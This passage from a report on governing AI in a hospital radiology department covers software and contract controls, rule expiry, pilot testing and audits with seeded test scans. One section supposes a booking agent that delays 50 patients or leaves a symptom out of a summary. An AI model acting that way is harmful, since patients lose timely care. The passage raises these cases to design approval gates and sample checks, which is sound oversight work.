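Staff may treat the appendix as optional, but some of its contents may be legal duties, such as keeping logs that an investigator may need after an accident. The hospital should mark these items as legally required and allow time for them. It should also expect every department to ask for a place on the first page. Before adding a clause there, it could require the department to show which harm the clause would stop, using the same kind of diagram as the hospital used for the scans.

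### Controls in software and contracts

Some rules work better if staff don't have to remember them. The hospital's scan list can show every unread scan with the time remaining, move overdue scans to the top and treat unlabelled ones as urgent, although someone still has to watch the list. In the construction incidents, companies had put engineering controls in place 73% of the time, compared with 47% to 54% for other types of control. But once in place, engineering controls worked only 48% of the time, barely more often than procedures.

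Software can also enforce a rule when it shouldn't. If a power cut leaves hundreds of scans without labels, treating them all as urgent would make the real emergencies hard to find. The duty radiologist needs a way to override the list, and the system should record each override so that managers notice if the practice becomes routine.

The hospital needs a contract for anything that only the vendor can do. KHI supplies a sample clause and suggests a one-page form that asks vendors whether their products use AI and what they do with the hospital's data. The Joint Commission and CHAI advise deciding before purchase who will monitor a tool, and agreeing on how the vendor will report updates. But KHI acknowledges that a department may have little power to negotiate when the AI is part of an existing platform. A small hospital might have to accept the vendor's terms or find another vendor.

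Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, propose automating much more. One program would continuously check whether an AI system complies with the law, and another would repair any faults the first one found. They argue that manual checks can't keep up with systems that change constantly. Their paper sets design goals but reports no trial. They warn that wrongly declaring a system compliant is an especially serious error, because the fault then goes unrepaired. The problem of checking outside suppliers' information without direct access to it is also unsolved, so the hospital couldn't rely on such a program to confirm what its provider says about training data.

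### Testing a rule on the people who must follow it

Before adopting the new clauses, the hospital could ask 12 radiologists how they would apply them to some invented cases. For example, does a ten-second glance count as reading a scan in full, and who reads Friday's scans if the duty radiologist is ill? If the radiologists' answers differ, the wording needs revising.

A trial of this size will probably find common misunderstandings but will often miss rare ones. If 20% of radiologists would misread the clause, the chance that at least one of the 12 will do so is 93%. If only 2% would, the chance is about 22%. A written exercise also tests understanding rather than behaviour, so the hospital should then try the clause for a few weeks, including nights and weekends. Staff might use the trial to argue for less work. Their objections are useful if the deadline is impossible to meet, but radiologists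 shouldn't be able to drop an essential control just because it is tedious.

### A date for removing the rule

Expiry dates make it easier to remove safety tasks that have built up, because each rule ends unless someone defends it. The hospital could let each documentation rule lapse after two years unless its owner shows that someone used the resulting records. Essential rules would be reconsidered on a set date but would never lapse automatically, because otherwise a missed meeting could end the review of non-urgent scans.

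American hospital accreditation offers a precedent for cutting rules on a large scale. Healthcare Innovation's *Joint Commission Streamlines Approach to Accreditation* reports that the Joint Commission removed 714 requirements from its hospital programme and organised the rest under 14 goals. National Quality Forum's *Joint Commission Launches a Transformative Approach to Healthcare Accreditation* adds that it had already announced a cut of 400 in 2023. The new manual also shows hospitals more clearly which requirements come from the federal government and so can't be dropped.

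A rulebook can list fewer requirements without imposing fewer duties. According to ASHE's *Joint Commission Standards Receive Significant Updates*, the Joint Commission merged two chapters on buildings and fire safety and cut their 396 elements by 48% for hospitals, to about 206. If some of the remaining elements combine several old ones, those elements may have more parts than before. These reports also don't show whether patient safety changed.

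Raheemy and colleagues warn that an organisation that cuts rules too broadly may weaken something that protects people. The hospital can reduce this risk by checking each expiring rule against its diagrams. It can also tell staff that they no longer have to do the task the rule required, so that the task doesn't remain an unwritten expectation.

### New risks and general-purpose AI

A list based on known harms will miss some new ones. If staff report an unfamiliar failure, the patient safety lead could issue a temporary rule the same day. It would lapse after 90 days unless the hospital traced the harm and decided to keep the rule. This lets the hospital act quickly without adding a permanent clause after every incident.

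Requirements for general-purpose AI are harder to write because nobody can list everything that might go wrong. Suppose the hospital lets an AI agent book follow-up scans, and the provider replaces the underlying model several times a year. A list of the current model's typical mistakes would soon be out of date, but the hospital can still list what the agent can do, such as reading records, sending messages and cancelling bookings. Software outside the model can block every cancellation until a member of staff approves it, whichever model the agent uses.

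The hospital would then repeat its scope test whenever the agent gained a new ability. Under UNMC's policy, new models or material changes in autonomy "may require additional review". A firmer version would read, "A new permission stays off until the patient safety lead has traced the harm it could cause."

An agent with limited permissions can still cause harm. An agent allowed to move bookings could delay 50 patients by a week without cancelling anything, and one that only writes summaries could leave out an important symptom. The hospital could limit how many bookings the agent may move in a day. It still needs someone to compare a sample of the summaries with the records, and it may decide not to use the agent where a missing symptom would be dangerous.

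### Measuring whether the control was applied

The hospital could have followed 59 of its 60 original clauses, a compliance rate of 98%, while leaving every non-urgent scan unread. Overall figures are also a poor guide to the worst outcomes in mining, where ICMM found no consistent link between a company's injury rate and its death rate. Organisations therefore need to measure compliance with each essential control separately.

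The hospital should start the review with the scanner's own records, because the ranking software's logs would leave out any scan that never reached it. At 150 non-urgent scans a day, a 30-day month has 4,500. If radiologists finish 4,410 full readings on time, they have applied the control to 98% of the scans.

That figure still doesn't show whether the readings were any good. To find out, the hospital could add 40 old scans with known bleeds to the month's queue, without telling reviewers which ones they are. The system would have to keep these out of real patients' records and stop the phone call to the treating doctor. If reviewers find 34 of the 40, the formula from the construction study gives

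98% × 85% = about 83%

At the earlier rate of about 27 missed bleeds a year, the review would catch about 22 or 23 in time and miss four or five. The hospital would not have learned this from the 98% figure. The result is approximate, because a sample of 40 is consistent with a true detection rate from about 71% to 93%, and real bleeds may be harder or easier to spot than the test cases. Several months of tests would narrow the range.

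ICMM warns that an absence of accidents doesn't prove that controls are working, since one control can fail while another prevents the harm. A hospital's perfect record on the rule to phone within 15 minutes can mislead in a similar way, because if nobody reads the scans, no radiologist finds an urgent condition to phone about.

As in the mine, three people can share the checking. An imaging supervisor compiles the figures, the head of radiology reviews them every week, and the medical director decides what to do when they fall below a set level, such as 95% of scans read on time. The medical director should first call in another radiologist and keep the ranking software running. If the software has become less accurate, the imaging manager can go back to the previous version, provided the contract lets the hospital keep it.
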